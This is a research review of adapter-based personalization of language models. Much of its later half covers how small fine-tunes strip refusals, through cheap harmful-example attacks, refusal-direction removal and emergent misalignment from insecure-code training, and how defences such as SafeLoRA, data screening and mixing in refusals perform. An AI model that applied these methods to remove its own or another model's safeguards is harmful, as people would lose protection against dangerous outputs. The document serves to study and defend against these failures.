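Thinking Machines Lab describes SDFT's retention as robust across learning rates, but at the highest rate the adapter lost nearly half its correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning at the middle rate lost none. The two scores of 8 are also suspicious. One came before the science training, which raised it to 63, although science questions can hardly teach tool use. The model may have been answering in a format the scoring program couldn't read. If so, the collapse at the highest rate may not be forgetting either.

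The first stage supports SDFT more clearly. Learning tool use lowered the ordinary adapters' science scores by 9 to 17 points, while SDFT's scores changed by −1 to +7 points. SDFT's advantage on the new skill is less certain. When the company reran the original code with Qwen2.5 7B, SDFT answered only two more tool-use questions correctly than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Sparse memory fine-tuning reduces forgetting by limiting which weights can change. In the model that Lin and colleagues used, one feed-forward layer is replaced by a table of a million memory slots, and each token reads only a few of them. For every batch, the software counts how often the model reads each slot i and computes

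$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}.$$

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, and n(i) is how many of the |B| batches of ordinary text read it. A slot scores highly if the new fact uses it often and ordinary text rarely does. Training then updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots. In the trivia experiment, the score on unrelated questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as it did with LoRA.

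The base model must have such a memory layer, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after pretraining and also reports minimal forgetting. A provider could perhaps store each customer's changed slots separately, as it would an adapter, but Lin and colleagues updated a single model and didn't test this.

### Updating an adapter in one pass

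A hypernetwork can produce an updated adapter without a separate training run for each user. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, that turn a text into an adapter in one pass. The email company could give one of them a firm's new product guide. Both can handle longer histories by processing the text in pieces and joining the resulting adapters, but the joined adapter's rank grows with each piece, as it does when the company adds an adapter every month.

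WASP avoids this growth by keeping a fixed-size summary of each user, as a set of numbers that takes up 8.7 megabytes. When new messages arrive, the hypernetwork starts from

$$Z_t=(1-\Lambda)Z^{(0)}+\Lambda Z_{t-1},$$

where $Z_{t-1}$ is the previous summary, $Z^{(0)}$ is a starting point common to all users, and Λ is a learned setting for how much to keep. It revises this mixture using the new messages and outputs a new adapter. Once a history reached 20,000 tokens, training a new adapter on all of it took more than 100 times as much computation as one WASP update.

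On product reviews, most of the benefit came from the first batch of messages. ROUGE-1 was 0.279 without personalization, 0.329 with an adapter made from only the first batch, and 0.336 with continued updates. On abstracts, the scores were 0.399, 0.401 and 0.405, so the later updates added slightly more than the first batch, but the total gain was small. A fixed-size summary must eventually drop details, although Xie and colleagues found no decline over the histories they tested.

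### Why an adapter fits only one base model

Training fits an adapter's A matrix to directions in the activations from the layers below. Those layers produce different activations in a new base model, so a direction that used to mark the opening of an email may now mean something else or nothing.

An old adapter often won't load on a new version of its base model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B with its successor, Qwen3.5-2B. The newer model has 24 layers instead of 28, and three-quarters of them use a different kind of attention, without the same query, key and value matrices. Its vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000.

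An adapter can load on a new release of its base model and still lose accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained film-tagging adapters for 19 users on Qwen3-4B and copied them to a later release with the same architecture. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The copied adapters still beat a general film-tagging adapter trained for the new release, which scored 44.5%, so about half the benefit of personalization remained.

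Customers of a closed service can't choose when this happens. Under OpenAI's schedule for October 23, 2026, even a firm that tuned GPT-4.1 nano as soon as it came out would get only 18 months of use.

A firm that still has its training file can reuse it to train a different model. If the file is lost and the firm's contract allows training on the tuned model's answers, the firm should run that model on a large set of typical requests before the shutdown and save the answers. It could then use them as training examples for the new model.

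### Moving an adapter to a new model

Some researchers try to convert the adapter's weights directly. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of the old and new models' weight matrices and uses that alignment to translate the adapter, without any training data. It reports successful transfers between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter from the start to directions that the base model already uses, so that the adapter can move between related versions of the model. It demonstrates this on image generators.

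Such conversions can fail badly. Chen and colleagues tried LoRASuite, a published method, on an upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, two small Microsoft models. The new model tagged 8.9% of films correctly with the converted adapters and 26.3% with no adapter. The released code didn't support these models, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the equations, and the original might do better.

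Heirloom, their own system, transfers the adapter's behaviour instead of its weights. It is designed for phones that have kept the films' descriptions but not the user's tags. For every film, the old model and adapter assign a probability to each of the 15 possible tags. The phone saves these probabilities, unloads the old model, and trains an adapter on the new model to reproduce them. The two models can have different vocabularies because Heirloom compares only their tag probabilities.

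| Film-tagging accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model with general film-tagging adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| New model, retrained on descriptions and tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
| Heirloom, with stored descriptions | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Heirloom, with descriptions invented by the new model | 53.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% |

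Heirloom came close to retraining without using the tags, because the old adapter often reproduces the user's tags for films it was trained on.

Retraining is usually better when the original data is available. On headlines, retrained adapters scored 0.8 to 1.0 ROUGE-L points higher than Heirloom on a 100-point scale. For the 4-billion-parameter model, retraining took about 10 minutes on a phone and used 5% of its battery, while Heirloom took 38 minutes and used 20%. Heirloom also tends to preserve the old model's mistakes, because it learns from that model's answers rather than the user's choices.

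Even a successful transfer changes individual answers. With Heirloom, the new model mistagged 13–15% of the films that the old model had tagged correctly, compared with 15–21% with standard retraining. The employee could notice new errors after an upgrade even if average quality stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested only single upgrades, so it is unknown whether errors build up over years of upgrades.

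### How close this comes to continual learning

If the company updates each adapter every month, each employee's assistant can keep learning new habits and, less reliably, new facts through changes to its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues, again changing all the weights, trained a model on natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. Putting the right article in the prompt gave 91% without any training, so retrieval remains the simpler choice for facts that change often.

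Updates to a customer's adapter don't change the shared model. If 300 firms each teach their adapters to fill in a new customs form, the base model still can't do it, and the next firm to sign up has to teach its own adapter from scratch. To pass the skill on, the provider would have to train a shared adapter or the base model on what those firms taught their adapters, which would end the separation between customers. With continual learning on shared weights, which Cursor practises, improvements and mistakes both reach every user at once.

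In return, separate adapters are easy to roll back. A year of monthly versions for ten thousand employees takes up about 10 terabytes and costs around $200 a month to store at the earlier example price. If the employee's June update makes her drafts worse, the company can restore her May version without affecting anyone else, and she loses only what her adapter learned in June.

Undoing an older update is harder. If the March update included a bad batch of mail and every later update built on it, the company has to restore the February version and repeat the updates since then without that batch, which it can do only if it kept the rest of the mail. If it had trained a separate adapter each month, it could remove just the March adapter, but the later ones were trained with that adapter switched on and may not work properly without it. Old versions also become useless once the provider retires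 their base model.

There is little evidence on how well adapters work over months or years of real use. Kim and Kim used real people's writing in date order, but those people had written it without the adapters. Chen and colleagues had no usable dates and split the histories at random. In practice, the employee would send many drafts that her adapter wrote, and the next update would train on them. Updates might then reinforce the adapter's habits, including ones she doesn't share but didn't bother to correct. To find out, a provider would have to follow users for at least a year and compare regularly updated adapters with ones it left unchanged.

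## How small fine-tunes weaken or remove safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's refusals as well as its other abilities. Researchers usually report the damage to refusals as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

The best-known early evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, as well as Meta's open Llama-2-Chat. About ten examples designed to undo refusals removed most of them, which cost less than 20 cents with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary instruction data also weakened refusals, but by less. Deliberate attempts to remove refusals later succeeded on stronger hosted models, including GPT-4 (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*,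 2024).

Deliberate removal is fairly easy to explain, because the customer trains the model to drop its safety behaviour. It is stranger that fine-tuning on ordinary data can also cause this loss, and this matters more to the email company, whose client firms only want their greetings and product names right. Researchers call this kind of training benign fine-tuning, meaning that the data has no harmful content and nobody intends to weaken safety.

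### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA, each for five passes through the data, and measured attack success on a benchmark by Qi and colleagues. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

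| Model and method | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

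After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, a Llama model answered 75% of harmful requests, up from 6%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another instruction collection, had about the same effect. Guo and colleagues also tested a Llama model trained to refuse with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Its attack success rate rose from 0% to 67%.

LoRA did much better. After training on the same 100 examples, both models answered slightly fewer harmful requests than before. After 5,000 examples, Qwen's rate had barely changed, but Llama answered 45% of the harmful requests. The employee's 2,000 emails fall between those two sizes, and a large firm's correspondence would far exceed both.

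This doesn't show that a low-rank update itself protects refusals, because the full fine-tuning in this experiment was harsh enough to damage the model's general ability. Llama's MMLU score fell by more than 13 points after training on 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was barely better than guessing. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited, which is fair compared with a 69-point rise in attack success, but few firms would deploy such a model.

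The LoRA runs may have had the opposite problem, with the adapter keeping its refusals because it had hardly learned anything. Their learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines found the best ratio to be about ten, and 100 examples gave the adapter only about 20 training steps. Alpaca has no answer key, so the experiment can't show how much each model learned.

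Guo and colleagues also gave some models extra safety training before tuning them, using either 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusals. All of these models then had an attack success rate of 0%, but this was a poor guide to the rate after tuning. After LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama model with 256 extra examples answered 58.8% of harmful requests and the one with 10,000 answered 31.2%, compared with 44.8% for the model without extra safety training. For Qwen, both versions ended up worse than the model without it, at 21.2% and 16.7% compared with 9.1%.

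### Results that disagree

Other experiments contradict the mild LoRA results. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on 5 to 200 Alpaca examples for seven models, including the same Llama and Qwen models. After training, most of the seven answered nearly all of 50 harmful test requests. Guo and colleagues had trained larger adapters on data from the same collection.

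Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues scored replies by combining a search for certain strings with Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, while Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge. Different training settings may explain more. Someone would have to run both setups with the same judge to find out.

In another experiment, benign training increased one model's refusals. Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 Alpaca examples in a single pass for their survey of fine-tuning security. Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% of 100 harmful requests before training and 95% afterwards, while Qwen3-4B went from 100% to 99%. The choice of test questions would not easily explain Llama's 13 extra refusals, although another training run might give a different figure.

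The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the 45% attack success that Guo and colleagues measured after training on the same number of Alpaca examples. The model sizes and test requests differ, and one adapter was trained for five times as many passes over the data as the other. Perhaps Llama-3.2-3B also had more room to improve, since it initially answered 18% of the harmful requests. Instruction data can teach a model to respond sensibly in general, which may include declining some requests it used to answer. The two groups' Qwen results agree much more closely.

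Studies of fine-tuning on mathematics data disagree in a similar way. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, though harmful data had a larger effect. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, but in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* they report that the share of harmful replies rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. *RefusalGuard* presents a remedy, so its case is stronger if ordinary LoRA does badly. Both results could also be right, because a model that stops refusing may still give a harmless answer.

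Fine-tuning a model on professional advice can weaken its refusals even when the advice is correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that after such training, a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's. A Qwen model's rate fell by 31 points when it answered directly and by 9 points when it reasoned first, though the 9-point drop was within the noise. The paper describes these results as exploratory because none was a planned comparison.

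So benign LoRA training can do anything from slightly improving refusals to removing most of them, and nobody can yet predict which will happen with a given model and dataset. None of these experiments trained on a person's mail, so the email company can't assume that its adapters will be like the mild cases.

### Three explanations for the loss

One explanation concerns the opening words of an answer. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

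$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The base model can already complete a refusal that opens with an apology, just as it can complete an answer that opens helpfully. Fine-tuning on instruction data trains the model to start helping immediately, so it affects the same opening tokens that refusals depend on.

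If this is right, restoring the opening words should restore the refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by making damaged Llama models begin every answer with an apology, without changing any weights. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model with 256. The opening words therefore matter a great deal, but the second model still answered about a third of the requests after apologizing. Its later tokens must have changed too, or safety training had never affected them.

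Another explanation is that refusal may depend on a single direction in the model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it from the activations can disable refusal. A rank-1 adapter can similarly remove a direction from a matrix's output, as the earlier example showed.

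Lee and colleagues tried removing several candidate directions from six models. In four models, removing at least one of them detectably reduced refusals, while removing a random direction had little effect. In the other two, no candidate produced a detectable drop. The direction that worked differed between models. The one found with Arditi and colleagues' method worked for Qwen and for SOLAR, a Korean model, but in Llama the clearest effect came from removing the direction along which its activations varied most. Explaining refusal by a single direction is therefore too simple, although a few directions that differ between models may still explain it.

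These experiments show that deleting a direction can remove refusal, but not that training on Alpaca removes it in the same way. Lee and colleagues tried to connect the two with a fragility score, computed from a model's activations before any tuning. Among the models that were safe at the start, the one with the lowest score also had the lowest rate of harmful answers after training on 200 examples, but this is a correct prediction about only one model. The score also adds up contributions from every layer without adjusting for the number of layers, so it tends to be higher for models with more layers, regardless of how they refuse.

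Guo and colleagues propose a third explanation, in which the tuned model still recognizes a harmful request but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing. Their first evidence comes from measuring how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For a small change Δ, the shift in the model's answers to harmful requests is approximately

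$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,$$

where F is a matrix estimated from the model's gradients. F has a few directions along which a small change in weights makes a large difference, and many along which it hardly matters. Averaged over the model, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. In this sense refusals depend on a low-rank part of the weights.

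Safety training then reduced the sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. The corresponding rise for science questions was 1.2-fold.

Part of this pattern may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues estimated F from the squared gradients on correct refusals. These gradients are tiny when the model already gives the refusal a probability of 99%. At 50%, the error on that token is 50 times as large, and squaring makes the difference larger still. Sensitivity would therefore fall after safety training and rise after refusals fail, whatever made them fail. This doesn't explain why sensitivity rose only in the last layers.

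To see which words the model favoured at each layer, Guo and colleagues also applied its final output step to the intermediate activations, just before it wrote the first token of an answer. They compared the scores of typical refusal words and typical compliance words. In the tuned model, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. This counts against the idea that benign training erases the model's recognition of harm, at least in the Llama model they examined.

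They then copied activations from the safe model into the tuned one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words, and they concluded that the final layer is the main cause of the change. The 96.9% figure is weak evidence for this, because the model computes its next token directly from that state, so copying it would carry over almost any difference between the two models. The smaller effect of copying activations from earlier layers is stronger evidence, because it means the tuned model's later layers could still override them.

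Refusals also came back quickly. Ten examples of refusing were enough to return attack success to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Fine-tuning probably hadn't erased the knowledge needed to recognize a harmful request. But fifty refusals could also teach a model to refuse more of everything, and only a test with harmless requests that look dangerous would distinguish between these explanations.

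The choice of fine-tuning examples affects how much refusal weakens, but it can't be the main cause. An older theory holds that it is, because a few examples happen to push the weights in directions that conflict with refusal. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least. Training the ordinary Llama model on them still produced attack success rates of 52.7% and 66.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. For the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, one method's set produced a higher rate than random examples did, at 70.6% against 63.4%.

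The other three accounts conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues measured activations at the first token of the answer, so their results can't distinguish a fault in the last layers from a fault in the opening words. The pathway they describe could also lie along the few directions that Lee and colleagues found. The accounts disagree most clearly about where in the model refusal occurs. Lee and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were most distinct at different depths in different models, which fits badly with a single weak point at the output. All three accounts are somewhat speculative for adapters, because the detailed measurements of damage come from full fine-tuning.

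### Emergent misalignment

A model can keep its refusals and still become less safe in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026) describes such a case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The tuned model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so in about 20% of its answers to eight selected open-ended questions, while the original model almost never did.

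Betley and colleagues used control models to find out which part of the training mattered. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had given a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a security class. So the insecure code alone wasn't responsible. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user, and applied it to other subjects.

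These models mostly still refused harmful requests, so a provider that checked only refusals might approve them. An email assistant with this problem would still refuse to help with a crime, but would give reckless advice to a client who asked an innocent question.

The effect also appears after training on bad advice. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a Llama model trained on risky financial advice scored 41 percentage points higher on a measure of self-interest than one trained on prudent advice. Training on the prudent advice didn't change the score. With a Qwen model that reasoned before answering, the difference was 6 points, and it disappeared once the analysis left out replies that took no position.

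Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust the phenomenon is. They trained two adapters on Qwen2.5-14B, one at rank 1 and one at rank 32, using 6,000 finance questions that each had a risky answer and a safe one. Training alternated between risky and safe answers in three phases. During training, they regularly asked the model eight harmless questions of the same kind, 50 times each. GPT-4o mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and replies below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence counted as misaligned.

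The rank-1 and rank-32 adapters both became misaligned soon after training on risky advice began, so the effect doesn't need many trained weights. The rank-1 adapter did have a much larger scaling factor, which multiplied BA by 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapter. Switching to training on safe answers then appeared to remove the misalignment within 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

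That recovery depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model again. The adapter may have been learning partly from how long a good answer was.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claims, but their results support a narrower conclusion, that answer length explains much of the apparent cure and its permanence. Length doesn't explain why the model became misaligned, and they acknowledge that the effect is real. Betley and colleagues' controls are also hard to explain by length, since the code stayed the same when only the reason for requesting it changed. Rao and colleagues make a stronger case against claims about the mechanism. Earlier work had reported that a rank-1 adapter's weights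 turn sharply in a new direction when misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases.

They also ran StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' findings, and it means a low attack success rate can't rule out misalignment.

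The danger for the email company is that an adapter may learn bad behaviour from the examples in a firm's correspondence. If a firm's sales staff routinely hide defects from clients, the firm would supply thousands of emails that contain no harmful request and nothing that a filter for violence or hate would catch. It is unknown whether training on such emails would have the same effect as training on insecure code. The experiments used data made up almost entirely of bad answers, while most real correspondence is about routine matters such as late samples.

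### Safety scores need capability scores beside them

Many of these disagreements come from how researchers choose training settings and score the results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues (June 2026) argue that a safety score means little without evidence that the tuned model can do its job. They propose training on tasks with checkable answers, choosing the settings that give the best accuracy, as a customer would, and only then measuring safety. Guo and colleagues' LoRA models may have stayed safe because they learned little, and this procedure would remove that doubt.

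They tested this on four models and four such tasks. They trained each adapter for five passes, at ranks 16 and 64, and then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful, for the most accurate adapter in each case.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
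| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science, with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Science, one-letter answers | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Reading, yes-or-no answers | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

In 14 of the 16 cases, harmful replies fell or rose by less than 8 percentage points. Qwen3 4B, which started much worse than the others, improved on three of the four tasks. The two alarming results both came from Qwen models fine-tuned to answer science questions with a single letter.

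Those models had learned the format so thoroughly that they often answered harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, although they would not help anyone commit a crime. The evaluation therefore counted the loss of conversational ability as a loss of safety. Counting the replies as safe would also be misleading, because the models were incoherent rather than well behaved.

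Measured safety also depends on when in training the model is tested. In these experiments, safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. A customer would probably choose a late version, so a researcher who stopped after one pass would report damage that the customer might never see. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers. The pattern isn't universal, since Li and colleagues saw refusals improve after one pass and Guo and colleagues saw them collapse after five.

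Refusal and harmlessness are also separate measures. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on Alpaca and scored refusals and harm with separate judges, more replies complied with a request than were harmful, because some models answered safely without refusing, for example by explaining a danger in general terms. For the smallest Llama model, one measure often improved while the other worsened.

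*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that simple text matching undercounts refusals after fine-tuning, by an amount that depends on the model's style. An adapter that has learned to write like a curt employee may decline with "no, can't do that one", and a program looking for "I'm sorry, but I cannot" will count that as compliance. The email company's adapters are meant to change the model's style, so this error would affect nearly all of them. The paper instead uses a language model from a different family to judge the replies. It also uses 350 harmless prompts to check whether a model has started refusing too much, and repeats the training five times with fresh samples of data.

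Even with a good judge, the choice of test questions can reverse the conclusion. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on one set of questions in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' collection and more on another. The contrast is starker in Guo and colleagues' results. On their main benchmark, the ordinary Llama model answered 6% of harmful requests, while the version with 10,000 extra safety examples answered 60% after tuning on 100 harmless examples. On StrongReject, the figures were 55% and 53%, so by that measure the tuning only cancelled the extra safety training.

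Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, alongside every safety score, so that readers can spot models whose output no longer makes sense. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the model was tuned for. Both suggestions are sensible, though they tested only models of up to 8 billion weights, in English. Their main proposal is harder to follow for an adapter that teaches style, because there are no correct answers to score an employee's writing style against. The company would have to use the rougher comparison with held-out emails and have people read a sample of the replies to harmful requests.

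## Protecting safety behaviour in customized models

The email company can try to keep its adapters from weakening refusals by screening the training data, changing how it trains, testing and repairing each finished adapter, or filtering the model's inputs and outputs. A provider that trains and serves the adapters itself can impose all of these measures on its customers. A customer who holds the weights can use most of them but can also skip any of them.

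### Screening the training data

Screening training data helps a lot when the data contains harmful examples. In the survey by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B refused at least 95% of harmful requests after LoRA training on harmless data. When 250 of the 5,000 training examples (5%) were harmful questions with answers, the models answered 96% and 94% of harmful requests, respectively. A filter that caught all 250 would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

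A filter that caught 96% of 250 harmful training examples would let ten through. In *RefusalGuard*, LoRA training on ten harmful examples left Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B answering between 67% and 75% of harmful requests. Ten harmful examples would probably do less damage among thousands of ordinary emails than on their own, but a filter still has to catch nearly all harmful examples. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, so even a perfect filter for harmful content can't guarantee a safe adapter.

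Screening takes little computation. A classifier as large as the base model needs about a sixth of the arithmetic of three training passes to read the employee's 300,000 tokens once. Screening lowers the adapter's quality, though, because the filter also throws out legitimate mail such as angry complaints, which a firm may most want help answering.

### Adding refusals and training more gently

The company can also add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, so that the adapter is trained to refuse them while it learns the employee's style. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which safety examples improved safety when they made up 3% of the data. For the employee's 2,000 emails, that would mean about 60 refusals and 3% more training. Too many refusals could make her assistant refuse ordinary requests, so the company also has to test for that.

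Mixing helps much less when the data is harmful. Li and colleagues tested Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples. They added 200 harmful examples to a set of 2,000. Lisa reduced the share of harmful outputs from 89% to 78.5% for the Llama model and from 90% to 77.5% for the Qwen model. Accuracy on the customer's task didn't fall, but few providers would release a model that gives harmful answers this often.

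A variant called Backdoor Enhanced Alignment puts a secret phrase before the safety examples during training. The provider then adds the same phrase to every request, which is meant to trigger the refusals. The method works only if the provider controls the prompt, since a customer running the model could drop the phrase. When Li and colleagues used the method against attackers who edit weights directly, versions with and without the phrase differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, so the phrase may matter less than the training.

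Gentler training has mixed results. Guo and colleagues tested a method that steers training towards weights where small changes barely affect the error. With full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it lowered Qwen's attack success rate from 64% to 33% and preserved more of the model's general knowledge. Llama's rate fell only from 75% to 63%, and after 5,000 examples Qwen did slightly worse than with ordinary training. Such methods typically compute the gradient twice per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

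Stopping training early is not generally safer, since the adapters that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested often became safer again in later passes. A lower learning rate may preserve refusals just because the adapter learns less, so a company that tries one should compare the safety of adapters that perform equally well on held-out mail.

### Projecting an adapter with SafeLoRA

Another approach limits the directions in which an adapter can change the model. SafeLoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, corrects an adapter after ordinary training and needs no extra data. It compares the finished chat model with the pretrained model it came from. For each weight matrix, the difference is

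$$V=W_{\text{chat}}-W_{\text{pretrained}},$$

which contains everything that post-training changed, safety included. The method then builds a matrix that projects onto the directions in V,

$$P=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

and measures how much the adapter's correction, ΔW, resembles its own projection. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, so that

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\,P\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert\,\lVert P\Delta W\rVert}<\tau,$$

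SafeLoRA replaces ΔW with PΔW. The brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose the correction to some output is (3, 4) and post-training changed only the first direction. The projection is then (3, 0), and its cosine similarity to the correction is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. The correction is unchanged if the threshold τ is 0.5, but a τ of 0.7 removes the second component, including any information it held about the employee's style. Hsu and colleagues found that projecting about 11% of the layers gave a good balance between safety and task performance for Llama 2 7B, compared with up to 35% for Llama 3 8B.

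If V is square and invertible, the formula makes P the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of Llama 2 7B, which are square, so their good results with this version presumably come from rounding or from a step that the formula leaves out.

In practice they recommend a faster substitute,

$$C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert},$$

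which took 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17. This isn't a true projection, because doubling V doubles C. Where post-training changed the weights only slightly, C can shrink the adapter's correction to almost nothing. Some of SafeLoRA's benefit may therefore come from partly switching the adapter off in certain layers. To find out, someone could shrink the same layers by the same amount without changing their directions.

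The test also doesn't check whether an update works for or against safety training. The update −V would turn the chat model back into the pretrained one, yet lies entirely along the directions that SafeLoRA keeps. Ordinary training may rarely produce such an update. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 with the fast version of SafeLoRA scored 1.055 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is safest.

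Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA independently. For each task they picked the most accurate plain adapter, the most accurate SafeLoRA adapter, and the SafeLoRA adapter with the fewest harmful replies. The table gives each adapter's accuracy, then its share of harmful replies, for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | No adapter | Plain LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
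| School mathematics | 45.9%; 5.1% | 68.5%; 6.9% | 67.8%; 3.2% | 49.7%; 2.5% |
| Science, with reasoning | 48.1%; 5.1% | 74.1%; 3.6% | 69.9%; 6.7% | 67.7%; 3.3% |
| Science, one-letter answers | 76.4%; 5.1% | 85.6%; 6.5% | 85.6%; 5.2% | 82.8%; 1.8% |
| Reading, yes-or-no answers | 72.0%; 5.1% | 90.8%; 7.8% | 90.7%; 10.0% | 90.4%; 7.1% |

In mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA adapter halved the harmful replies with almost no loss of accuracy, while the safest one lost most of the gains from training. On science with reasoning, SafeLoRA's best accuracy was four points lower than plain LoRA's, and it gave harmful replies more often.

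In nine cases across the study's four models, the most accurate SafeLoRA adapter came within about a point of plain LoRA's accuracy. Harmful replies fell by more than a point in five cases, hardly changed in two and rose by one or two points in two. The two largest drops came from the Qwen models that plain LoRA had taught to answer everything with a single letter, so those drops probably reflect more coherent answers as much as better behaviour.

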